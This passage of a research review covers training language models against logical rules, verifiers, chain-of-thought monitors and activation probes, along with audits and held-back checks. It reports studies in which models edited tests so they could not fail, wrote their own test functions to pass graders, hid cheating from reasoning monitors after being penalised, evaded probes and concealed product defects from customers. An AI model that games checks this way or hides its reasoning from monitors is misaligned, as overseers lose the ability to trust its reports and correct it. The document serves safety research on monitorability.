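Even a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong cannot tell from the training record which ones. In any world that contains both correct answers and accepted errors, swapping their labels gives another world that also contains errors and has the same record. Any judgement about a particular accepted answer is right in one of these worlds and wrong in the other, so the monitor is wrong with probability at least one half in at least one of them. Runs A and B above are such a pair. A developer would see one answer replace another but could not tell from the record whether the new answer was correct.

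Moya and colleagues use the term "selective control" for adjusting training so that errors become rarer but correct answers do not. A developer who could do this might not need to identify the errors, but no method can guarantee it in both of the swapped worlds. The adjustment depends only on the training record, so it would be the same in both worlds, and whatever reduces errors in one reduces correct answers in the other.

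The third result covers common safeguards. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model limits how much the probability of an accepted error can change, but does not determine whether it goes up or down. If the divergence is 0.02, that probability can move by at most 10 percentage points. Moya and colleagues also tested a penalty on the size of the reward gradient, evaluated each run under both labellings, and found no setting that achieved selective control under both. Without the penalty, training achieved it at every recorded time under one labelling and never under the other. With the strongest penalty, training never achieved it under the first labelling and did so less than a quarter of the time under the second.

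The label swap resembles an older argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which considers an agent whose observed reward may differ from its true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot cannot tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is corrupt, because every possible true reward has an opposite that, with a matching distortion, produces the same observations. If any distortion is possible, every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

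### What the proofs leave open

These results concern guarantees and do not imply that every monitor fails on every task. A monitor that always flags the most common accepted answer as suspect would be right in run B, but it cannot determine that it is in run B.

The proofs also stop applying once someone can rule out one of the two worlds, which they can do with task knowledge, a second true rule, or outside labels. A person who reads "train 0 goes east" and knows that the puzzle asks for a general rule can reject the answer, although the verifier accepted it. Casting out nines accepts 1801 as the product of 23 and 47, but casting out elevens rejects it. If an expert checks a random sample of 200 accepted answers and finds 18 wrong, the developer can estimate that 9% of accepted answers are wrong. More verdicts from the same rule could not have provided that estimate.

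The growth condition holds exactly only for gradient flow with a fixed rule and a fixed set of prompts, and it applies to only one moment in training because the gradients change as the model learns. The three limits require much weaker assumptions. Their proofs hold for any training method that uses only the record, including methods with random steps. They also hold if the rule sometimes rejects correct answers, because this only adds to the worlds that the developer must consider.

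### Correcting training with audits

To get around these limits, Moya and colleagues use audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct. The simplest correction adjusts the parameters to make the audited errors less likely. Because the answers share parameters, this may also make correct answers less likely.

Their solution, projected audit correction, first removes the part of the push that would change acceptance. At that moment, acceptance keeps growing as fast as it would have without the correction, so any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers. If the audits cover all the errors the model might make and the correction is stronger than the pressure from the reward, errors become rarer and correct answers more common. Moya and colleagues also prove that

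q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)),

where λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on the errors, and *D* is an upper limit on the pressure towards them. The first term, which comes from the initial errors, dies away. The second can persist. With D = 1 and λκ = 5, for example, the bound settles at 5%.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving twelve digits in total. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so a model that copied the hint passed without doing the task. The researchers first trained the model on examples of solving the task, copying the hint and making mistakes that the verifier rejects. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds.

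| | Correct | Accepted errors | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |

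GRPO alone reduced the rule's detection rate from about 44% to less than 1%. With audits, the violation rate ended up almost as low as with GRPO alone, but nearly all the answers that passed were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 labels per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

Projection made no lasting difference. The projected version was ahead after five rounds, with 85.0% correct answers against 65.6%, but the simpler version caught up. The test also favoured the theory in some ways. The researchers planted the shortcut, the audits were never wrong, and errors already made up 56% of accepted answers before GRPO started. In the simplest model, errors take over from that starting point anyway. The language-model experiments do not show what happens when errors start as a small minority.

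### Choosing which answers to audit

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on LeetCode programming problems, where Qwen3-4B could pass by writing its own test function for the grader to run. About a quarter of its answers cheated this way at the start. Without audits, the share rose to 53% by the last ten of 40 training steps. Auditing a third of the accepted answers at random, with a fixed penalty for each cheat, hardly helped, and the share still ended at 46% to 56%. Cheating almost disappeared within about ten steps when the audits used the same penalty and budget rule but targeted the problems where the fewest answers passed. The targeted audits also used about half as many labels, because less cheating left fewer accepted answers to check.

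Targeting audits works because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. In a group of 16, an accepted error receives an advantage of 2.56 if only one other answer passes, but 0.56 if eleven others do. An audit therefore removes the most reinforcement of errors in groups where few answers pass.

The size of the penalty mattered just as much. Suppose four of 16 answers pass and all four are cheats. If an audit lowers their reward to that of an ordinary failure, all 16 answers earn the same and the model learns nothing from the group. A failure earns 0.5 and a pass 3.5, so Li, Wang and colleagues instead gave the cheats −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it. This exactly reverses the push towards cheating. When they only lowered the reward to that of a failure in the eight groups with the fewest passes, cheating ended at 46%, no better than with eight random groups.

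Random audits had worked in the digit task, where Moya and colleagues counted each error found in a one-quarter audit four times and made the correction at least as large as the training step. Similar weighting also suppressed cheating in Li, Wang and colleagues' second environment, a number puzzle in which the model could change the target. However, accuracy on new puzzles ended 6 to 12 points lower than with targeted audits, apparently because the large weights made training noisier. Both results fit the theorem's condition that a correction must outweigh the pressure towards errors. On LeetCode, even targeted audits failed with a budget of 10% of accepted answers, but they succeeded with 20%.

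The evidence is still limited. *Checking the Checkers* notes that every defence it reviewed against exploitable errors of this kind rests on a single model, judge or task, and Li, Wang and colleagues add only two environments and short training runs. They also assume that the audit, which on LeetCode was the problem's full test suite, is reliable. If wrong programs pass both the grader and the audit, training rewards them as if they were correct, and a record of both sets of verdicts cannot reveal them.

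## Training against detectors that read a model's reasoning or activations

Logical rules and software tests check a model's outputs, but developers can also look for misbehaviour in the process that produces them. Many language models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can check this text for signs of cheating. A probe can detect similar signs in the model's internal activations. These detectors can flag a bad answer that passes every test.

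Developers can use a detector in training by penalising the misbehaviour it finds. As with a logical rule, the question is whether the detector stays informative afterwards. Researchers have measured how much misbehaviour some detectors still detect after such training. Their results can help predict what happens to rules, although detectors differ from rules in ways that limit the comparison.

### Penalties for bad thoughts

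The best-known experiment is in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI was training a reasoning model to complete code so that all its tests passed, and used GPT-4o to monitor it. The model often stated its plans openly in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", so the monitor caught far more cheating when it saw both the reasoning and the actions than with the actions alone.

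In a further experiment, OpenAI lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The penalised model cheated less than one trained without the penalty and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In its reasoning for one task, the model discussed possible causes of a bug, then edited the test so that it could not fail.

The monitor in this experiment read only the model's reasoning. OpenAI points out that the model could not have cheated this way if the monitor had also seen its actions. The result therefore applies to the detector used to penalize the model, and other detectors might still have worked.

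The hidden cheating appeared later in training. Early on, according to the accompanying paper, the penalty made the model more capable without making it cheat more than the unpenalised one. OpenAI nevertheless advises developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models, because it will be hard to tell when a model starts hiding its cheating. If users need to see reasoning that meets content policies, a separate model can summarise it.

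*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such results. If breaking a safety instruction earns more reward on average than obeying it, even after penalties from an imperfect monitor, training can favour violations that the monitor misses. More training can then make the model less safe. A better monitor helps, but the incentive remains as long as violations earn more reward on average after penalties.

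### Pressure on the reasoning by accident

An obvious precaution is to reward or penalise only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, found that this does not fully protect the reasoning, for two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning as well. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper's two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training. (Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning.)

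*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants can have the same effect. A developer can therefore make the reasoning less useful as evidence without penalising it.

Developers also sometimes penalise the reasoning by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning too. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

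If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have increased from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

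Developers may also lack the tests to notice a problem with a model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error gave the reward function access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the chain of thought in less than 0.01% of samples in Opus 4.6's training, mostly near the end. The reward process also had access to the reasoning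 of the earlier Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. If 0.01% are affected, the chance is about 1%. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and checks whether the reward changes.

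It is unclear how much harm these errors did. Redwood Research believes that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doubts that the errors are the main cause. It suspects that Claude models do not distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their outputs, so training on outputs also changes the reasoning. This explanation resembles the first mechanism in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

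### The Most Forbidden Technique

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned OpenAI's advice into a general prohibition in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argued that developers should train on a model's final output but never on the process that produced it, or on what they learn by analysing that process. Developers use this analysis to detect misbehaviour, he reasoned, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had made a similar argument in 2022. He wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

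Mowshowitz extends the prohibition beyond rewards. Suppose developers use a monitor to find tasks on which a model cheats, then repair those tasks. The next round of training no longer rewards the cheating the monitor found, but it still rewards any cheating the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledged this risk, though it had found no evidence of the effect. Taken literally, the prohibition would rule out almost any response to an alarm. But Mowshowitz also calls the pressure a detector can supply precious and tells developers to use it wisely, which suggests that he would allow some uses.

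Following the prohibition would not guarantee honest reasoning. In a comment Mowshowitz includes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic points out that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning without being trained to do so.

### Direct and indirect pressure

Other safety researchers replied in 2026 that a blanket prohibition goes too far. All alignment training relies on some imperfect measure of good behaviour. They think a measure based on activations can be acceptable if developers keep other measures that do not share its weaknesses. They rely mainly on experiments with probes and on a distinction between direct and indirect pressure.

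Suppose a model's reward *R* for an answer *y* is its score on the task minus a penalty that grows with the probe's reading. Standard reinforcement learning for language models moves the parameters in the direction

(R − b) ∇ log P(y),

where *b* is a baseline such as the average reward, and P(y) is the probability of the answer. The probe affects only the number *R*. Training makes flagged answers less likely, but it does not calculate how to produce the same answer with different activations. Taufeeque and colleagues prove this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). If a developer instead added the probe's reading to a differentiable loss, as with a constraint loss, gradient descent would pass through the probe and adjust the activations directly to lower the reading.

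Indirect pressure, such as OpenAI's penalty, can still defeat a detector because the model can change what it writes. Taufeeque and colleagues also found models that kept cheating but wrote text that got low probe scores, but they could prevent this by making two penalties large enough, one for triggering the probe and one for moving away from the original model. With these penalties, all four models in the study were honest and passed the tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat.

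Probes can also stop working when nobody trains against them. Performance is often measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result from Taufeeque and colleagues in which ordinary RLVR, with a reward that did not involve the probes, lowered the AUROC of deception probes to an average of 0.376 on tasks unlike those they were fitted on. A new probe fitted on the relevant task separated honest from cheating answers perfectly, so the activations still contained the information. Adding a penalty based on the probe did not make this drift worse.

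*Features as Rewards* (Prasad et al., 2026) used probes to reduce false claims. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims, the model retracted or corrected them, and other probes graded the result. When run with the probes, the trained model was 58% less likely to make false claims than the original. To keep drift from affecting the reward, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The reward also depended on whether a language model judged the corrections clear and substantial. After training, the probes still worked as monitors.

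This task may have been unusually favourable, because a model that does not know a fact can always say so. Honest behaviour may be much harder to find in other tasks. Another study, *Steering RL Training*, eliminated cheating on programming problems with a probe that was only about 80% accurate, but found signs of evasion in a minority of runs. Other research has shown that models can learn to evade some probes when the reward favours the behaviour the probes are meant to detect.

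The critics do not defend training on the chain of thought in the same way. If such training moves some of the reasoning out of the text, no monitor that reads only the text can recover it. After training against one probe, however, developers can still fit others using different data or different layers of the network. It is still unknown how much these probes share the first one's weaknesses.

### Restoring monitorability by training

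Training can also make reasoning more useful to a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for output *oᵢ* and its own reasoning *zᵢ* is

[log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))] / (length of oᵢ).

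Suppose there are four pieces of reasoning, and an output has a probability of 80% after its own and 20% after each of the others. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(0.80/0.35) = 0.83, before dividing by the length. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero. Averaged over many samples, the reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

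A model might raise this reward by giving words meanings that a monitor cannot understand. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model's outputs after a given piece of reasoning can move from what the original model would have written. They also concentrate training on the least informative reasoning. The method uses no examples of misbehaviour or verdicts from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

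They first tested it on a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained to cheat on programming exercises without revealing that it was cheating. The monitor read only the reasoning, while hidden tests showed which programs worked. The table gives their published rates as approximate numbers per thousand answers.

| | Before recovery | Mutual information alone | Mutual information with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
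| Cheating answers | 863 | 107 | 266 |
| Cheating, flagged | 12 | 58 | 99 |
| Cheating, missed | 851 | 49 | 167 |
| False alarms | 4 | 179 | 29 |
| Correct programs | 112 | 207 | 486 |

The method with the limit worked better. It raised the monitor's detection rate from 1.4% to 37.4%, so the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, and raised its false-alarm rate from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit, the detection rate reached 54.5%, but the false-alarm rate was 20.1%, and about two-thirds of the answers were neither correct nor cheating.

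Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where the reasoning shows what the model was already doing, from replacement, where both the reasoning and the behaviour change. Replacement accounted for most of the increase in correct programs, so the training fixed many errors and made some of the others visible.

In a second test, GPT-OSS-120B had learned to conceal product defects from customers after training on documents that described such concealment and a monitor looking for it. Before the recovery training, it denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about a defective product, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. Afterward, it denied the defect in 24.5% of such conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Undetected denials fell from about 336 to 17 per thousand conversations about a defective product.

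In the third test, training had shortened the reasoning to save money. A language model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average rating had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480. Recovery training regained 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it regained only 23.6% of the loss.

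The method also helped with models whose reasoning had not been damaged. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a probe's accuracy at predicting whether the response would be safe rose from 71.4% to 80.2%, averaged over safe and unsafe cases. Anwar and colleagues did not train the model on the probe's readings, so the improvement did not come just from the model learning to satisfy the probe.

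Anwar and colleagues caution that they themselves induced the failures in the recovery tests, and that later training might undo the gains. Once mutual information is a training target, a high score on it is weaker evidence that a monitor can understand the reasoning, so the results from the separate monitors matter more. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes a similar precaution in its reinforcement learning experiments, using one model to judge the reasoning during training and three others as monitors in the evaluation.

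### Alarms and passes from rules and detectors

Training against either a rule or a detector can favour errors that the check does not flag, which can make a pass less informative. The limits that Moya and colleagues proved apply to both. OpenAI knew that its model was still cheating only because the company had another way to identify cheating.

They differ in what an alarm means. Using the earlier notation, the share of flagged outputs that are actually bad is

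wd / [wd + (1 − w)f].

A true rule that is evaluated correctly has a false-alarm rate *f* of zero, so this share is 100% before and after training. Now suppose that 10% of a model's answers involve cheating, and a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the honest ones. About 82% of its alarms are then justified. If training halves the cheating but the detector then catches only 5% of what remains, just 12% of its alarms are justified. Training would probably reduce false alarms too, since they also reduce the model's reward, but even with *f* at 0.2% the share would be only 57%. Training can therefore weaken both inferences from a detector, but only one of the two from a true rule.

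The distinction between logical constraints and detectors is less sharp in natural language, where many rules are usually but not always true and so behave like detectors. A language model that judges whether two answers contradict each other is also a learned detector, even if the rule it applies is true.

Logical rules and these detectors also differ in what a model must change to stop an alarm. A forecaster that gives an event 70% and its negation 45% must change at least one number to satisfy the negation rule. OpenAI's model could edit a test exactly as before and change only the reasoning that preceded the edit. Satisfying a rule therefore always restricts the outputs, though sometimes in a useless way, while a model can satisfy such a detector without changing its outputs. The experiments on hidden reasoning are good evidence that training can favour undetected errors, but they provide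 little evidence of how often a model that stops breaking a rule will have corrected its answer.

Developers can also work out a rule's blind spots in advance. Takemura and colleagues, for example, used their solver to list the unintended readings that satisfy a set of rules. Such a list shows which errors the rules could miss, but it doesn't predict which ones a trained model will make. Learned detectors usually have no such list, so developers have to look for blind spots by testing, and their findings may no longer apply once the model changes.

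However, developers can refit a detector to the new model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that probes fitted in situations where models answered truthfully had an AUROC near zero when the models gave false answers, meaning they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. In the original situations, "this is true" and "this is what the model will say" coincided, so the probes had probably learned the second. Contrast-consistent search has a similar ambiguity. Probes fitted on a mixture of truthful and deceptive situations reached an AUROC of 1.000, even on a model that had learned through reward training to answer falsely in every case of one kind.

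A rule cannot be refitted the way a detector can. If a forecaster has learned to answer "50%" to everything, no adjustment to the negation rule will make it informative again, so the developer needs a different rule. But refitting a detector requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour, and a developer whose old detector has stopped raising alarms may have none from the new model.

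## Held-back rules and other ways to keep a check informative

If a rule no longer exposes errors after it is used in training, a developer can test the model with a different rule, as long as training on the first has not also taught the model to satisfy the second. A held-back rule is one the developer doesn't use to train models or choose between them, so that it can still serve as a check. How well it works depends on transfer, meaning how much training on some rules affects whether a model satisfies others.

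### Negation, paraphrase and Bayes' rule

Fluri and colleagues used prompts as an easier substitute for training to test for transfer. In one prompt, they told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to begin each forecast by writing down the opposite question and then to answer both together. In another, they told the models to reword the question in a standard form and answer that version. The table gives the share of strong violations.

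| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

The negation prompt made both models more consistent on negation and less consistent on paraphrases. On Bayes' rule, one model improved and the other got worse, but there were only 51 groups of questions, and GPT-4's increase amounts to five of them. The paraphrase prompt did not improve consistency even on paraphrases, partly because the models did not produce the same standard wording each time.

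Paleka and colleagues corrected the answers instead. Their ArbitrageForecaster queries a model with several related questions, finds the consistent probabilities that a trader would move the prices to, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. For negation, it averages two estimates on the log-odds scale. The forecaster that gave a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 45% chance of failing in effect estimated its chance of passing twice, at 70% and 55%, and ArbitrageForecaster would return 62.8%.

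Even this does not guarantee consistency. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of that. The system returns about 55% for the first version and 65% for the second, because it pairs each with a different rewording. Applying the correction repeatedly to GPT-4o-mini further reduced violations of the targeted rule, most of all for negation, but it did not reliably improve the model's accuracy or its consistency on other rules. The experiment covered only a few rules, because each extra round of correction multiplies the number of questions, and it did not change the model's parameters.

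### Fine-tuning on implications

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) did change the parameters, using the semantic loss to train language models on rules such as "if an albatross is a bird, then it is an animal". They read each probability from the model's answer to a true-or-false question. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), explains that they added the premise's known truth value to the rule to prevent vacuous satisfaction, so the model learned from labels as well as logic.

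Macaw-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, was trained on facts about 7 entities and tested on 85 others. Among rules whose premise the model labeled true, the share its answers satisfied rose from 83% to 99%. Its F1 score on the facts rose from 0.81 to 0.96, so the gains in both consistency and accuracy carried over to unseen entities. However, the test used the same general rules as the training, and many of the new entities resembled the old ones.

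Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts, without the rules, taught the model to call nearly everything false. Its F1 score fell to 0.03, but its consistency fell only to 72%. A tester who saw only the consistency score would have thought the damage was modest.

Calanzone and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on one type of rule and tested it on others. The reverse of "if P then Q" is "if not Q then not P".

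| Rules in training | F1, facts | Negation obeyed | Implication obeyed | Reverse implication obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 34% | 45% | 48% |
| Negation | 0.22 | 48% | 14% | 68% |
| Implication, with known premises | 0.98 | 1% | 99% | 52% |
| Both | 0.75 | 82% | 76% | 82% |

After training on implication, the model answered plain statements almost perfectly but gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time, so most of its answers to the negated statements must have been wrong. Checking the negation rule, which was not used in this training, revealed a fault that the F1 score did not show.

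Calanzone and colleagues describe most of the transfer as positive. Reverse implication improved in every row of their table, but training on negation cut adherence to implication from 45% to 14%. Their text reports that negation training improved factual accuracy, while the table shows a small loss. They recommend training on the rules that matter for the intended task, or on all of them together when in doubt. Training on all the rules gave the best average consistency, but it would leave a developer with no held-back rule.

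### Unseen constraints on language-model outputs

IFBench, the benchmark on which DeepSeek V4 Pro earned full credit for "No. 0 1 2 3 4", was originally built to test whether models' skill at following instructions transfers to new types of constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built it because models had overfitted to IFEval, an older benchmark with only 25 types of constraint (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). Many models scored above 80% on IFEval, while leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on IFBench's 58 new types.

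They also wrote 29 types for training, called IFTrain, which overlap with neither benchmark. The table shows satisfaction rates before and after training with program checks as the reward. The Qwen figures come from a later experiment, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | IFEval (familiar types) | IFBench (unseen types) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1% → 92.2% | 25.5% → 44.6% |
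| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 76.4% | 27.0% → 43.0% |

Improvements in following constraints clearly carried over to constraints left out of training, but in the Qwen experiment the answers got worse. On prompts outside the training set, the median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. Some answers in training contained only the words the constraint required. Scores on two benchmarks that also judge content fell slightly, by 1.8 points on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench.

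A developer who had held back IFBench's constraints as an independent check would have seen a gain of 16 points. Skills such as counting words transferred to those constraints, but so did a habit of neglecting the request, which helps with almost any constraint of this kind.

The outcome depends on what else the reward covers. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used programs to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to judge style and content. Their training raised a Tülu model's IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5% and improved its compliance with types of constraint outside the training data. Its score on AlpacaEval, which rates the general quality of answers, rose from 7.9 to 22.0. By contrast, training on program checks alone lowered the AlpacaEval score of Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model from 33.5 to 21.3. Goldstein and colleagues saw no collapse in length when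 most of the reward depended on required content.

### Rules of three, nine and eleven

Casting out nines shows exactly when a held-back rule stays informative. Suppose a clerk's multiplication errors are random in size. Casting out nines detects eight-ninths of them, the same test with threes detects two-thirds, and the test with elevens detects ten-elevenths.

The clerk now learns to pass the test of nines by changing digits until the remainder fits, without redoing the multiplication. Every remaining error is a multiple of nine, and therefore of three, so the test of threes detects none of them, although nobody trained the clerk on it. The test of elevens still detects ten-elevenths of them, because a random multiple of nine has a one-in-eleven chance of also being a multiple of eleven.

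A held-back rule unrelated to the trained ones therefore keeps its detection rate, but a developer also can't expect the training to remove the errors it detects. Training may reduce the errors that a closely related rule detects, but the model may also satisfy that rule without fixing the underlying errors.

A held-back rule unrelated to the one used in training can help distinguish repair from formal compliance. If its detection rate stays the same, its violations fall only when errors do. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a held-back rule that catches half of errors would have flagged 100 of the 200 wrong answers before training. Afterwards it would flag 50 if training had corrected half of the wrong answers, but still 100 if training had only made them comply with the trained rule. This comparison assumes that the detection rate is unchanged, which only labelled answers can confirm.

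Some relations between rules can be worked out in advance by logic. Reverse implication follows from implication and negation together, so a model that always obeys those two must also obey reverse implication, even if its answers are wrong. Similarly, the probability rule for three events follows from applying the two-event rule twice. Neither would be much use as a held-back rule after training on the rules it follows from. The IFBench constraints have no such logical connection, and only an experiment could show that they would improve together.

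### Reserving families and generating fresh cases

Developers can reduce the risk from related rules by holding back whole families of rules, such as every rule about conditional probability. The model then gets no training on those rules and may follow them poorly. Llama-2-7B obeyed the negation rule 1% of the time when training covered only implication, and 82% of the time when it covered both.

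Fresh test cases for an existing rule take less work to write than a new rule, and they show whether a model has learned the rule or only the examples in its training. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, among other constraints, and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the range used in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.

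Programs can generate such cases in bulk. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 consistency tests from questions about events up to 2028, so no model could have learned the outcomes. They also suggest choosing several rules at random for each question, because they expect that a model would struggle to satisfy a wide variety of rules without a coherent picture of the world.

Testing a rule on new cases does not help if the model satisfies it only in form. For example, Qwen's answers shrank on new prompts too. Renaming the trains in the logic puzzles did expose shortcuts, but only because the new names invalidated the lists that models had written.

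### Searching for violations

After training, violations may be too rare for random tests to find. Developers can instead search for inputs that provoke them. Fluri and colleagues did this for a chess engine, using a genetic algorithm. The engine's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of random positions, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% of cases in three runs of the search. Because the search favoured positions with large inconsistencies, it found fewer small ones than random sampling did, with changes above 0.05 in about 9% of cases instead of 15%.

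A rate found this way is weak evidence about ordinary use, and it is no longer a lower bound on the share of ordinary answers that are wrong.

Paleka and colleagues suggest a similar search during training, in which a second agent chooses the tests it expects the forecaster to fail. This might make it harder for the forecaster to exploit any one rule, though they have not tried it. Any rule the agent uses would become a training rule, so the developer would still need other rules for the final check.

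### Looking for loopholes before training

A developer can also test the verifier before a model learns to exploit it. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a program generates answers known to be right or wrong and runs them through two verifiers, the one intended for training and a stricter one. Wrong answers that only the training verifier accepts point to loopholes.

Ray first planted common bugs in verifiers. A mathematics verifier that accepted the first number in the text passed 83.2% of wrong answers, and a code verifier that trusted printed output passed 55.7%. Such bugs are easy to find. A simple search that could only submit ready-made answers and see the reward found a loophole in the mathematics verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. In another experiment, an optimiser that kept and varied high-scoring answers reached an average reward of 0.967, but a stricter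 verifier accepted only 15.4% of its answers.

The stricter verifiers accepted no wrong answers, but Ray designed them with these bugs in mind. The results for existing open-source validators are more informative:

| Validator | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Inputs it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| SymPy-based checker | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
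| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | – | 0 of 80 |

All ten of math-verify's false acceptances were answers that mentioned the correct value in prose without marking it as final. Whether these are errors depends on what the developer requires. The SymPy-based checker avoided them by accepting fewer formats, so it could reject correct answers in training. The last column shows that the validator for JSON, a structured data format, could not read any of the inputs, so its results only look perfect.

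The same exercise is worth doing for logical rules. A tester can submit constant answers, empty answers, and answers that swap two concepts, and count how many pass. A model in training may still learn a way to pass that the tester did not think of.

### Using up a held-back rule

Developers usually train several candidate models and compare them. If they pick the one that breaks a held-back rule least often, the rule has influenced the model, even though no loss or reward included it.

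Part of the problem is luck. Suppose 20 candidates all break a rule on 10% of cases, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 200. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, and the lowest will be about 6% on average. If the developer retests the candidate with the lowest rate on fresh cases, its rate will return to about 10%.

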